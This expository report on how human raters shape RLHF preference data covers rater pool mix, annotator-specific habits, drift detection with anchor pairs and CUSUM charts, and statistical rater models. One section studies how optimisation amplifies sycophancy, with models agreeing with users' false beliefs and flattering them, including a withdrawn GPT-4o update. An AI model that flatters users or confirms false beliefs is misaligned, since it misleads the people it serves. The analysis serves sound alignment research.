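In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether the make-up of the rater pool affects the trained model. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. They then trained seven language models with DPO on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups and used GPT-4o-mini to score the results.

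Models trained on liberals' feedback scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' feedback. The difference between models trained on White and Black raters' feedback was 0.046. Models trained on women's feedback scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. The paper describes these differences as about three to five percentage points. All three were statistically significant, and each appeared only in the quality that the group's ratings covered.

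The experiment shows that the mix of raters can change a model's behaviour even when the number of ratings stays the same, but not that the groups would rank answers differently. Raters judged one answer at a time, and men gave lower toxicity ratings than women, so some of the effect may come from differences in how strictly the groups rate, which would cancel out if raters compared answers directly. Agreement within the groups was also limited, at 0.33 to 0.44 on toxicity after correcting for chance.

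How the researchers combined ratings mattered more than whose ratings they used. Training on every rating lowered toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for a majority vote and 0.039 for only the answers on which all raters agreed. Raters disagreed on about 85% of answers, so requiring unanimity left little to train on. The amount of data doesn't explain all the differences, though. Averaging the ratings lowered toxicity by 0.229, compared with 0.146 for keeping one rater's score, even though both methods give one score per answer. Averaging may have worked better because it retained some of the disagreement between raters.

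### Models that learn to recognise the annotator

A model may also learn habits specific to individual annotators rather than to the task. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) used three datasets of questions or sentences written by crowd workers. They trained BERT, an early language model, to answer the questions or classify the sentences. Adding the writer's ID to each example raised accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. The gain on CommonsenseQA was not statistically significant.

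The model could also identify some writers from their text alone, especially those who had written a lot. On OpenBookQA, its accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower when the test questions came from writers absent from the training data than with a random split. To check whether harder questions had caused the drop, the researchers took the most productive writers' questions out of the training data, then put a small part back. Accuracy on the rest rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, so the model had lacked examples of the writers' habits. There was little such effect on MNLI, which had about 400,000 examples spread more evenly among writers.

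These people wrote text, whereas some preference raters only click on an answer. Others also write the prompts, as in Anthropic's 2022 project, where a few people supplied most of the data. If one of them always asks about cooking and likes long answers, a reward model could learn to favour long answers whenever the prompt is about food. This would raise its score on a test set from the same raters. None of the experiments covered here measured how often this happens in preference data.

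### How optimisation enlarges a shared bias

Raters can share a bias because they are under the same strain, have adopted a new reading of the rules or consult the same chatbot. If that bias moves a 50% preference to 53%, averaging their labels won't remove it, and the reward model learns a reward gap of 0.12. The gap is small, but training then pushes the language model towards whatever scores higher.

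Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this step for answers that go along with a user's false belief. In the ideal form of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is its score and β is the strength of optimisation, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If all agreeing answers have one score and all correcting answers another, the odds of agreement change by a simple factor:

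new odds = old odds × e^(β × score gap)

Suppose the model agrees half the time before training and the gap is 0.12. After training at β = 1, it agrees 53% of the time, as often as raters chose the agreeing answer. With the same three-point rater bias, it agrees 65% of the time at β = 5 and 92% at β = 20.

Picking the best of several answers has a similar effect. If 20% of a model's answers agree with the user and all of them score slightly higher than the rest, the top-scoring answer out of four agrees with the user 59% of the time, and the top-scoring answer out of 16 does so 97% of the time. Selection has no such effect if the model never writes an agreeing answer.

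Real scores vary within each kind of answer. Shapira and colleagues show that under light optimisation, agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers have the higher average score. Under strong optimisation, a few very high scores can decide the outcome. For example, suppose correcting answers all score 1, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0 and 10% score 3. If half of the model's answers agree at the start, that share falls to 45% at an optimisation strength of β = 0.5 but rises to 85% at β = 2. A small test run could therefore show agreement falling even though stronger optimisation would increase it.

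To test whether real reward models favour agreement, the researchers wrote prompts containing a user's mistake and had a model generate 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Public reward models gave correcting answers the higher average score on most prompts, but favoured agreeing answers on roughly 30% to 40%. As the analysis predicts, picking the highest-scoring answer from larger samples increased agreement on that 30% to 40% and reduced it on the others. Optimisation therefore doesn't always make a model more sycophantic.

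The experiment starts from finished reward models, so it doesn't trace the tilt back to particular raters. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that the problem is worse when the person who writes the prompt also judges the answers, because a rater who holds a mistaken belief will prefer answers that confirm it. Their theory assumes unlimited labels and perfect optimisation.

Wu shows how such a failure can go unnoticed. He used reward models trained on corrupted labels to choose the best of up to 64 answers. With half the labels reversed, a reward model trained on the original labels rated the chosen answers no better than random ones. Yet the scores that the corrupted model gave its chosen answers kept rising as it had more answers to choose from.

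Users have also encountered models that agree too much. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. Shapira and colleagues cite public accounts that attribute such regressions to giving short-term preference signals too much weight. Outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from raters and how much from the way OpenAI combined its signals.

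### Why a shift between rounds has no single cause

Developers often collect labels in rounds and retrain after each one. Suppose warm answers win 52% of comparisons in January and 61% in June, so their lead in log-odds rises from 0.08 to 0.45. Between the two rounds, the vendor brought in new raters, the developer added a paragraph on empathy to the guidelines, and a new model wrote the answers. Any one of these changes could explain the whole nine-point rise, or two of them could have had large effects in opposite directions.

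More labels from the same two rounds wouldn't show how much each of the three changes contributed. Even if their effects simply add together, there are four unknowns (the January rate and the effect of each change) and only two measured rates. A third round in which all three factors change again would add one measurement and three more unknowns.

The causes also affect one another. If January's raters favoured warmth, training on their labels makes the June model write more warmly. June's raters may then be choosing between two warm answers, so they decide on accuracy or length instead. Warmth would seem to matter less in the June labels, although the raters' taste hasn't changed.

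Scores are also hard to compare across rounds. A rise in the average score of a model's answers from 1.2 to 1.8 between two separately trained reward models may mean nothing, because only differences between scores matter. Gaps between answers to the same prompt are easier to compare, but they depend on how careful the raters were. For an 80% preference, an increase in rater errors from 5% to 15% shrinks the gap from 1.21 to 0.90, which could be mistaken for a weaker preference.

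Anthropic's 2022 project had this problem, because its rater pool seemed to be improving while Bai and colleagues retrained their models each week.

### Whether label noise is tolerable at scale

Some researchers consider noisy labels a manageable problem. Wu cites earlier work in which reward models withstood random reversals of up to 30% or 40% of labels. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, give a theoretical reason. They prove that a model trained on noisy labels can rank nearly all new pairs correctly if the two kinds of example are well separated and there are enough of them. The tolerable error rate is

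½ − constant × ((2 + γ) / γ) × √(ln N / N)

where N is the number of labels and γ measures how tightly each kind of example clusters. If the constant were 1 and γ were 1, the limit would be 25% with 1,000 labels and 41% with 10,000. With looser clusters (γ = 0.2), it would be only 17% even with 10,000 labels. Im and Li's tests used statements that a given persona would or wouldn't agree with, which are probably easier to separate than two good answers to the same question.

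Disagreement rates in real preference data are often within this range. Gao and colleagues cite a finding that 19% to 37% of crowd workers' preferences were noisy, and Wu's 50 raters matched the HH-RLHF labels on only 56% of pairs. But some of these mismatches are differences of taste, so we can't assume they are all random errors.

For random errors, the optimistic view is mostly right about which answer in a pair scores higher. It's less reliable about what optimisation will do with the scores. Suppose raters compare one correcting answer with ten agreeing ones, which the model writes equally often. They prefer nine of the agreeing answers 60% of the time and the tenth, which is dangerous, only 1% of the time. The agreeing answers' average lead is

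(9 × 0.405 − 4.595) / 10 = −0.095

so light optimisation makes agreement rarer. If slips reverse 15% of the labels, the average becomes

(9 × 0.282 − 1.681) / 10 = +0.086

and light optimisation makes agreement more common. Every pair still has the same winner, but the errors have removed most of the penalty for the dangerous answer.

When the rater pool changes, the share of altered labels is a poor guide to the damage. In the concision example, changing the raters moved the result from 61% to 52%. That is a difference of only nine labels in every hundred, but it removed more than four fifths of the result's margin over 50%. Random errors would have to reverse 41% of all labels to have the same effect. A developer who tolerates 30% noise could therefore overlook the change, because nine points is well below that limit.

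Large datasets help least when raters drift in the same direction. Random errors can't create a preference, because when raters are evenly split on a pair of responses, the split stays at 50% at any error rate. A shared bias can move the split to 53%, and collecting more labels only makes the 53% estimate more precise.

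## How to detect and correct rater effects

To find out why raters' preferences have shifted, a requester needs a record of how each label was produced and some pairs that raters judge on more than one date. Statistical models can then correct part of the error, but most assume that every question has a right answer, so they can misclassify raters with unusual tastes as careless.

### Records to keep with each label

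Most of the methods in the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) take only the pairwise preference as input. A requester who wants to explain a later change needs five more facts about each label and usually can't reconstruct them afterwards.

| Record | What the requester can't tell apart without it |
|---|---|
| A code for each rater that never changes | Raters who change and raters who leave |
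| Times of posting, acceptance and submission | Tiredness late in a session and a slow change over months |
| Version of the guidelines | New rules and drift |
| Version of the model that wrote each answer | Careless raters and pairs that have become harder to judge |
| Order of the two answers, and of the pairs | A liking for an answer and a habit of picking whichever comes first |

The requester needs only a random code for each rater, and the vendor can keep the list that links codes to people. But if the vendor issues new codes every week, 50 people who work all year will look like 2,600 people who each worked for a week. A code also identifies an account rather than a person, so it would not have revealed the married couple who passed tasks to each other.

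Raters' preference for an answer's position can be mistaken for a difference in quality. Suppose raters pick the first answer in 55% of evenly matched pairs, and the requester always puts the new model's answer first. The new model then wins 55% of the time even though it is no better. If the requester shuffles the order and records it, the new model wins 55% of the time in first position and 45% in second, so the two models are tied.

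Changes in pay belong in the records too. In *Predicting Crowd Work Quality under Monetary Interventions*, Yin and Chen tested seven models that account for these changes, because pay can affect quality at the same time as learning or boredom does.

### Anchor pairs

Even complete records can't separate the effects of causes that changed on the same day. To separate them, the requester needs anchors, which are pairs that raters judge again at intervals. Continuing raters, new raters and some raters who have left the project all judge the same anchors.

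In the earlier example, warm answers won 52% of comparisons in January and 61% in June, after the raters, guidelines and model had all changed. Suppose the requester kept a sample of January's pairs as anchors and new raters supplied half of June's labels.

| Share choosing the warm answer | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing raters on anchors | 52% | 55% |
| New raters on anchors | — | 59% |
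| Whole pool on anchors | 52% | 57% |
| Whole pool on fresh pairs | 52% | 61% |

Continuing raters' labels have shifted three points on identical pairs, which is drift. New raters' labels are four points higher than theirs and make up half the total, so the change in the pool adds two points. The remaining four points appear only on fresh pairs, which suggests they come from the new model's answers.

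This calculation works only if the requester compares continuing raters with their own January labels. January's 52% might have been an average of 56% for raters who stayed and 48% for those who left. In that case, the continuing raters' 55% in June would be a drop of one percentage point.

Bringing back former raters helps explain the drift. Someone who left in February has not read the new paragraph on empathy or spent months with the newer model's answers. If former raters still choose the warm answer 52% of the time, something in the project probably changed the continuing raters' choices. If they have also reached 55%, the cause is more likely to be outside the project. People who agree to come back may be unusual, so their new labels also need to be compared with their own earlier ones.

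The requester can measure the effect of new guidelines by giving them to a random half of the raters two weeks before the rest. Any larger-than-chance difference between the two halves on the same anchors comes from the guidelines.

Raters may remember an anchor and repeat their old choice, which would hide drift. Long gaps between showings and mixing unmarked anchors into ordinary work both reduce this risk. A safer design splits the anchors at random into two sets. Half the raters judge set 1 in January and set 2 in June, and the other half do the reverse. Each set then gets judgments in both months, but no rater sees the same pair twice. This design measures drift in the pool, but it can't show whether individual raters still agree with their own earlier choices.

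Old anchors become easier to recognise as the model's style changes, as happened with the test items in OpenAI's 2019 project. The requester can add new anchors each quarter and keep some of the old ones, so each set overlaps with the previous one.

### How many anchor judgments are enough

Suppose raters match the staff's labels on 80% of anchor judgments in January and 74% in June. A z-score compares that fall with the variation that chance would produce:

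z = (0.80 − 0.74) / √(2 × 0.77 × 0.23 / n)

Here n is the number of judgments in each period, and 0.77 is the average of the two rates. With 200 judgments per period, z is 1.4, below the conventional threshold of 1.96. With 800, z is 2.9. If the true fall is six points, a requester has about a 30% chance of reaching the threshold with 200 judgments per period and about an 81% chance with 800.

The formula treats all the judgments as independent, as if 800 different people had each judged one pair. More often, the judgments come from a smaller group, perhaps 20 raters who judge 40 pairs each. If June's 20 raters are different people from January's, part of the fall may only be due to the change of raters. A correlation of 0.05 between judgments by the same rater multiplies the variance by 1 + 39 × 0.05 = 2.95, which reduces z from 2.9 to 1.7.

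Repeats help when the same raters judge the same pairs on both dates, because each rater's fixed habits cancel out. Only the judgments that changed then matter. Suppose 80 of the 800 matched the staff's label in January but not in June, while 32 changed in the other direction. The net loss is 48 judgments, or six points:

z = (80 − 32) / √(80 + 32) = 4.5

At the same rates, even 200 judgments would give a z of 2.3. But this test can mislead if two or three raters account for most of the changes. Calculating each rater's change first and then comparing the changes across raters is safer. If 20 raters' scores fell by an average of six points, with a standard deviation of 10, the standard error is 10/√20, or 2.2 points, and the fall is 2.7 standard errors. More anchors per rater make each rater's figure more precise, but averaging out real differences in drift requires more raters.

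### Adding up small changes

Comparing two dates can miss a slow decline, because each month's fall may be too small to notice. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, a tool from factory quality control, adds up small shortfalls as they occur:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + target − x_t − slack)

The sum S starts at zero, and x_t is the agreement rate in week t. The slack is usually half the fall the requester wants to detect, so it would be three points for a fall from 80% to 74%. Suppose the requester collects 100 anchor judgments a week and investigates when the sum exceeds 12 points.

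| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement (%) | 81 | 78 | 82 | 75 | 73 | 76 | 73 | 74 |
| Sum (points) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 11 | 14 |

In week 5, for example, the shortfall is seven points. Subtracting the slack leaves four, which raises the sum from 2 to 6. The sum passes 12 in week 8, even though no single week is more than two standard errors below the target (the standard error of a rate from 100 judgments is about four points). The sum was last at zero in week 3, so the decline probably began around week 4, and the requester can start by rechecking labels from week 4 onward.

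With this threshold, a real fall to 74% sets off the alarm after about five weeks on average. If the judgments are independent, false alarms occur roughly once in 450 weeks, so a requester who ran 20 charts, one for each rater, would get one about every five months. A matching chart for rises is also useful, because agreement can increase when raters start using the same chatbot.

Some methods look for drops in quality without using repeated items. In *Behavior-Based Quality Assurance in Crowdsourcing Markets*, Feldman and Bernstein (2014) drew on the same factory methods and explored fifteen traces of raters' behaviour as signs of such a drop, with preliminary results they considered promising. These signs may miss a change in a rater's taste, however, because the rater may behave exactly as before.

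Bakaev, Heil and Gaedke (2020), in *Distributional Ground Truth*, had 298 Mechanical Turk raters mark buttons, images and other elements in screenshots of university websites. They compared how often each rater used each category with how often 11 trusted labellers had used it on different screenshots. With 17% to 27% of the screenshots in the trusted set, their model could explain more than 80% of the variation in the raters' quality. A preference project could compare how often each rater picks the longer answer, as long as raters receive pairs at random. A rater with an unusual rate would differ from the rest but would not necessarily be wrong.

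### Estimating each rater's error rates

When several raters judge each item, a requester can estimate their error rates without knowing the right answers. Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (Jin, Carman and colleagues, 2018) describes its input as a list of who gave which answer to which question. For each rater, the method estimates how often they choose each option when the right answer is A, when it is B, and so on. It can therefore distinguish a rater who makes random slips from one who leans towards A.

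The program alternates between two calculations until the numbers settle. It uses the current error rates to work out how likely each answer is to be right, then uses those probabilities to update the error rates. Suppose a rater who is right 90% of the time says A, while two raters who are right 60% of the time say B. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, their relative probabilities are:

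A: 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144

B: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036

A has a probability of 0.144/0.180, or 80%, even though the majority chose B. In the update, this question counts as 0.8 of a correct answer for the first rater and 0.2 for each of the other two.

The overview *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) reports that methods of this kind beat majority voting by large margins on Mechanical Turk data. In *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (2015), Venanzi, Guiver and colleagues also used the time spent on each judgment. Their method assumes that raters who are much faster or slower than a task requires are less likely to have made a real attempt. It was up to 11% more accurate than existing methods at deciding whether a web link matched a name in a news article. But slower judgments were better on some tasks and worse on others.

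These methods work poorly when raters supply few labels. Venanzi and colleagues describe a dataset in which 1,960 raters sorted 98,980 tweets into five classes. Five classes require 20 error rates per rater, yet 30% of the raters had judged only 15 tweets. Later versions group similar raters and use the group's pattern to make up for missing data. Raters who copy each other cause a different problem, because the basic method counts their shared answer as independent confirmation. The 2024 overview describes versions that first look for such groups, and illustrates them with synthetic data.

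A consistent minority is a more serious problem for preference labels. Suppose seven of ten raters like neat rhymes and three like jokes. Each applies that taste perfectly, and the two tastes agree on 70% of pairs. The majority always follows the rhymes, so the program treats the rhyming poem as the right answer and estimates that the joke lovers are wrong 30% of the time. If it puts the rhyme lovers' error rate at 1%, each of their labels carries more than five times as much weight:

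ln(0.99/0.01) / ln(0.70/0.30) = 4.60 / 0.85 = 5.4

When the groups disagree, the program reports near certainty that the rhyming poem is better, although 30% of the raters preferred the other one.

Jin and colleagues distinguish raters' ability from their preferences using the example of judging whether a picture shows someone in fashionable clothes. Raters can reasonably disagree about which clothes are fashionable, but a rater who says yes to a picture with no person in it has made an error. Similarly, a requester could estimate error rates only from pairs in which one answer has a clear fault, such as a dangerous dose, so that differences in taste aren't counted as errors.

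### Reliability in pairwise comparisons

Crowd-BT, which Chen and colleagues published in 2013, adds a reliability figure for each rater to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(rater k picks A) = η_k × σ(s_A − s_B) + (1 − η_k) × σ(s_B − s_A)

The method takes the comparisons and rater codes and estimates a score s for each answer and a reliability η_k, between 0 and 1, for each rater. If answer A scores two points higher than answer B, a rater with η = 1 picks A 88% of the time, a rater with η = 0.5 picks it half the time, and a rater with η = 0.1 picks it 20% of the time.

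*Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) cites the 2013 work as evidence that the plain Bradley-Terry model performs badly when some raters are more reliable than others. It also describes how Crowd-BT handles sparse data. An answer that has won its only comparison would otherwise get an infinitely high score, so the method adds an imaginary answer that wins once and loses once against every real answer.

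*Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) tests Crowd-BT alongside a method that gives each rater a precision γ. In the Bradley-Terry version, γ multiplies the gap between scores, so the chance of picking A is σ(γ(s_A − s_B)). At a gap of two points, a Crowd-BT rater with η = 0.8 and a rater with γ = 0.5 both pick the better answer 73% of the time. At six points, the first picks it only 80% of the time and the second 95%. Crowd-BT therefore suits raters who click carelessly on everything, while the precision method suits raters who struggle with close calls.

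Either method gives each rater a single figure, which can be wrong for every subject they judge. A programmer who is right on 95% of coding pairs and 55% of medical pairs would get a figure in between, too low for coding and too high for medicine.

Ordinary preference data also lack the overlap these methods need. An answer often appears in only one pair, with only one label, so there is nothing to compare the rater's choice with. The requester has to give some pairs to several raters or estimate reliability while fitting the reward model. The second option measures raters against the reward model's predictions, so raters with unusual tastes again look unreliable.

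Crowd-BT can count the votes of raters with minority preferences against the answers they chose, which is worse than ignoring those votes. Suppose most raters like detailed answers, one consistently likes short ones, and Crowd-BT gives that rater η = 0.1. Whenever the rater picks a short answer, Crowd-BT counts the choice as evidence that the detailed answer is better.

Rater parameters can describe taste as well as error. To reduce overfitting, *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) fitted clinicians' judgments on mental healthcare questions with a Bradley-Terry model that had parameters for each rater. In a preference project, such a parameter could represent a rater's tendency to give short answers an extra half point. That would keep minority tastes in the model, but the developer would have to decide how much weight each taste should get.

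### Severity that changes between periods

Many-facet Rasch models extend the formula for essay marking, in which a pass depends on the essay's quality minus the rater's severity. They use a set of scores, each labelled with its rater and period. The versions that measure drift estimate the quality of each essay and a separate severity for each rater in each period. Raters have to score some of the same essays, because otherwise low scores could come from either a harsh rater or a weak batch of essays.

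*A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* (Uto, 2022) improved these estimates by assuming that a rater's severity in one period is usually close to their severity in the period before. The model also estimates how much each rater's severity tends to change between periods. In simulations where two raters scored each essay, this assumption reduced the typical error in the severity estimates from 0.40 to 0.28, on a scale where essay quality has a standard deviation of 1. When all the raters scored every essay, the error fell from 0.24 to 0.17. Some improvement was expected, because the simulated raters drifted as the model assumes.

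Uto also tested the model on 134 essays by Japanese university students. Ten raters scored them over four days, and five more did so under special instructions, which told three of them to change their severity from day to day. The severity of one rater, whom Uto had asked to become stricter, rose from −1.19 on the first day to 0.32 on the fourth. The typical daily change in severity was between 0.10 and 0.17 for eight of the ten ordinary raters and between 0.33 and 0.72 for the three who drifted on purpose. For one ordinary rater it was 0.37, which was higher than the figure for one of the three deliberate drifters.

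The same family of models can show which raters need retraining. *Using Generalizability Theory and Many-Facet Rasch Model to Evaluate In-Basket Tests* covers five raters who assessed tests for managerial positions. Their severities ranged from −1.01 to −0.33, but all five were consistent by the study's standard. A requester can adjust scores to correct for steady harshness, but no fixed adjustment works for a rater whose scores vary erratically. The study recommends retraining or replacing such a rater.

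Tracking drift over several years requires a stable group of raters. *A Bayesian hierarchical latent trait model for estimating rater bias and reliability* used almost 80,000 essay scores from more than 200 raters over five years. In the first four of those years, the median rater gave between 83 and 110 scores a year. A preference project that loses a quarter of its raters every three months would have few raters it could track for that long.

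General severity cancels out of pairwise choices, so a version for preference labels would have to track something else, such as each rater's lean towards longer answers:

P(rater r picks the longer answer in period t) = σ(score gap + lean_rt)

If a rater's lean rises from 0 to 0.4, their chance of picking the longer of two equally good answers rises from 50% to 60%. The formula treats a minority taste as a lean rather than an error, though it assumes that the lean is the same for jokes and medical advice. It also needs anchors, because fresh labels alone can't separate a change in a rater's lean from a change in the answers. Uto gave each rater the essays in random order, so the essays were about equally good each day, but in a preference project the answers change as the model improves.

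### Accuracy that changes from label to label

Other models track each rater's accuracy continuously. Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider (2010), in *A Probabilistic Framework to Learn from Multiple Annotators with Time-Varying Accuracy*, used a particle filter, which keeps many estimates of a rater's current accuracy and gives more weight to those that best fit each new label. The method needs no known answers and selects which raters to ask next. They report that it predicted the right label significantly better than asking every rater and taking a majority vote.

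Jung, Park and Lease (2014), in *Predicting Next Label Quality*, object that this work relied entirely on simulation and assumed that every rater's accuracy wanders in the same way. Their own model lets the pattern vary:

x_t = c + φx_(t−1) + random noise, and P(label t is correct) = σ(x_t)

They illustrate it with two raters, Alice and Bob, who each get five labels out of ten right. Alice alternates between right and wrong, while Bob starts badly and gets the last four right. Negative values of φ describe alternation like Alice's, and positive values describe gradual change like Bob's. Without noise, if c = 0.1, φ = 0.9 and the starting value is −1, Bob's chance of being right would be 31% on the first label, 35% on the second and 39% on the third, and would level off at 73%.

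Jung and colleagues tried the model on Mechanical Turk raters who had judged whether web pages were relevant to a search. Labels derived from its predictions were 79% accurate, compared with 71% for predictions from each rater's running average and 59% for the original labels. The model skipped any prediction between 30% and 70%, so part of its advantage may come from avoiding uncertain cases. In a related test, it predicted whether a rater would be right with 65% accuracy, which rose to 82% as it skipped more labels.

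This model needs to know whether each earlier label was correct. Jung and Lease, in *Modeling Temporal Crowd Work Quality with Limited Supervision*, therefore studied how to use a few known answers for initial training or periodic updates. For preference labels, the known answers would have to be the staff's choices, which go out of date when the rules change. If the requester rewrites the guidelines in March but keeps January's reference labels, raters who follow the new rules will seem to get worse. Methods without known answers, however, can't detect drift that the whole pool shares.

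### Choosing a remedy

No single remedy works for every rater effect, and some do harm when the requester has misjudged the cause.

| Fault | Remedy | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Raters misread the instructions | Retraining with explained examples | Replaces raters' tastes with the requester's if it covers matters of taste |
| A few raters supply most of the labels | A cap on labels per rater | Less practice for each rater and slower completion |
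| A new pool takes over | Overlapping cohorts | The requester pays twice for the shared pairs |
| A group's share of the labels changes | Reweighting | The result depends on fewer people |
| Raters click at random | Filtering | Can remove unusual tastes |
| The reward model learns individual raters' habits | A test set with unseen raters | Reveals the fault without correcting it |

Retraining changes only future labels. If raters misread a rule from March until May, the requester also has to discard or relabel the affected pairs. When a whole pool has drifted, the requester first has to decide which date's standard to apply.

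A cap on each rater's share of the labels can greatly increase the effective number of raters. In the earlier pool of 100 people, 20 did 90% of the work and the effective number was about 25. If each of those 20 may supply only 2% of the labels and the other 80 share the rest equally, the effective number rises to 80. But the 80 occasional raters then have to do six times as much work, and on an open market they may not want to.

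Overlapping cohorts would help a developer that is replacing general raters with physicians. If both groups label the same few hundred pairs before the switch, the developer can measure any difference in the tone they prefer and decide whether it wants that change before training on the new labels.

Reweighting can undo a change in group shares. In the earlier example, one group preferred the concise answer 70% of the time and another 40%, and the second group's share of the labels rose from 30% to 60%. The requester can restore the original balance by multiplying the first group's labels by 0.7/0.4 = 1.75 and the second group's by 0.3/0.6 = 0.5:

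0.4 × 1.75 × 70% + 0.6 × 0.5 × 40% = 61%

After reweighting, the concise answer is back at its original 61%. But 100 raters with equal workloads now count as about 73, because the result depends more heavily on the 40 people in the first group. Reweighting can't correct drift within a group or replace a group that has left entirely.

Filtering is safest when it targets carelessness. A rater who often reverses their own choices on clear-cut pairs is probably not reading them. If a rater repeats 95% of their choices but disagrees with the majority on 40% of pairs, they probably have different taste or have misread a rule, and the requester should ask them why they disagree before removing them. Filtering by consistency can also introduce bias, since removing the less consistent raters from PluriHarms also removed those who gave lower harm scores.

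To test whether a reward model has learned its raters' habits, the developer can keep all the labels from some raters out of training. Suppose the model correctly predicts 74% of new labels from familiar raters and 66% from the held-out raters. If both groups judged the same new pairs, harder pairs can't explain the eight-point gap. The held-out raters might still be less consistent, so the developer should also compare how often raters in each group make the same choice when they see a pair again.
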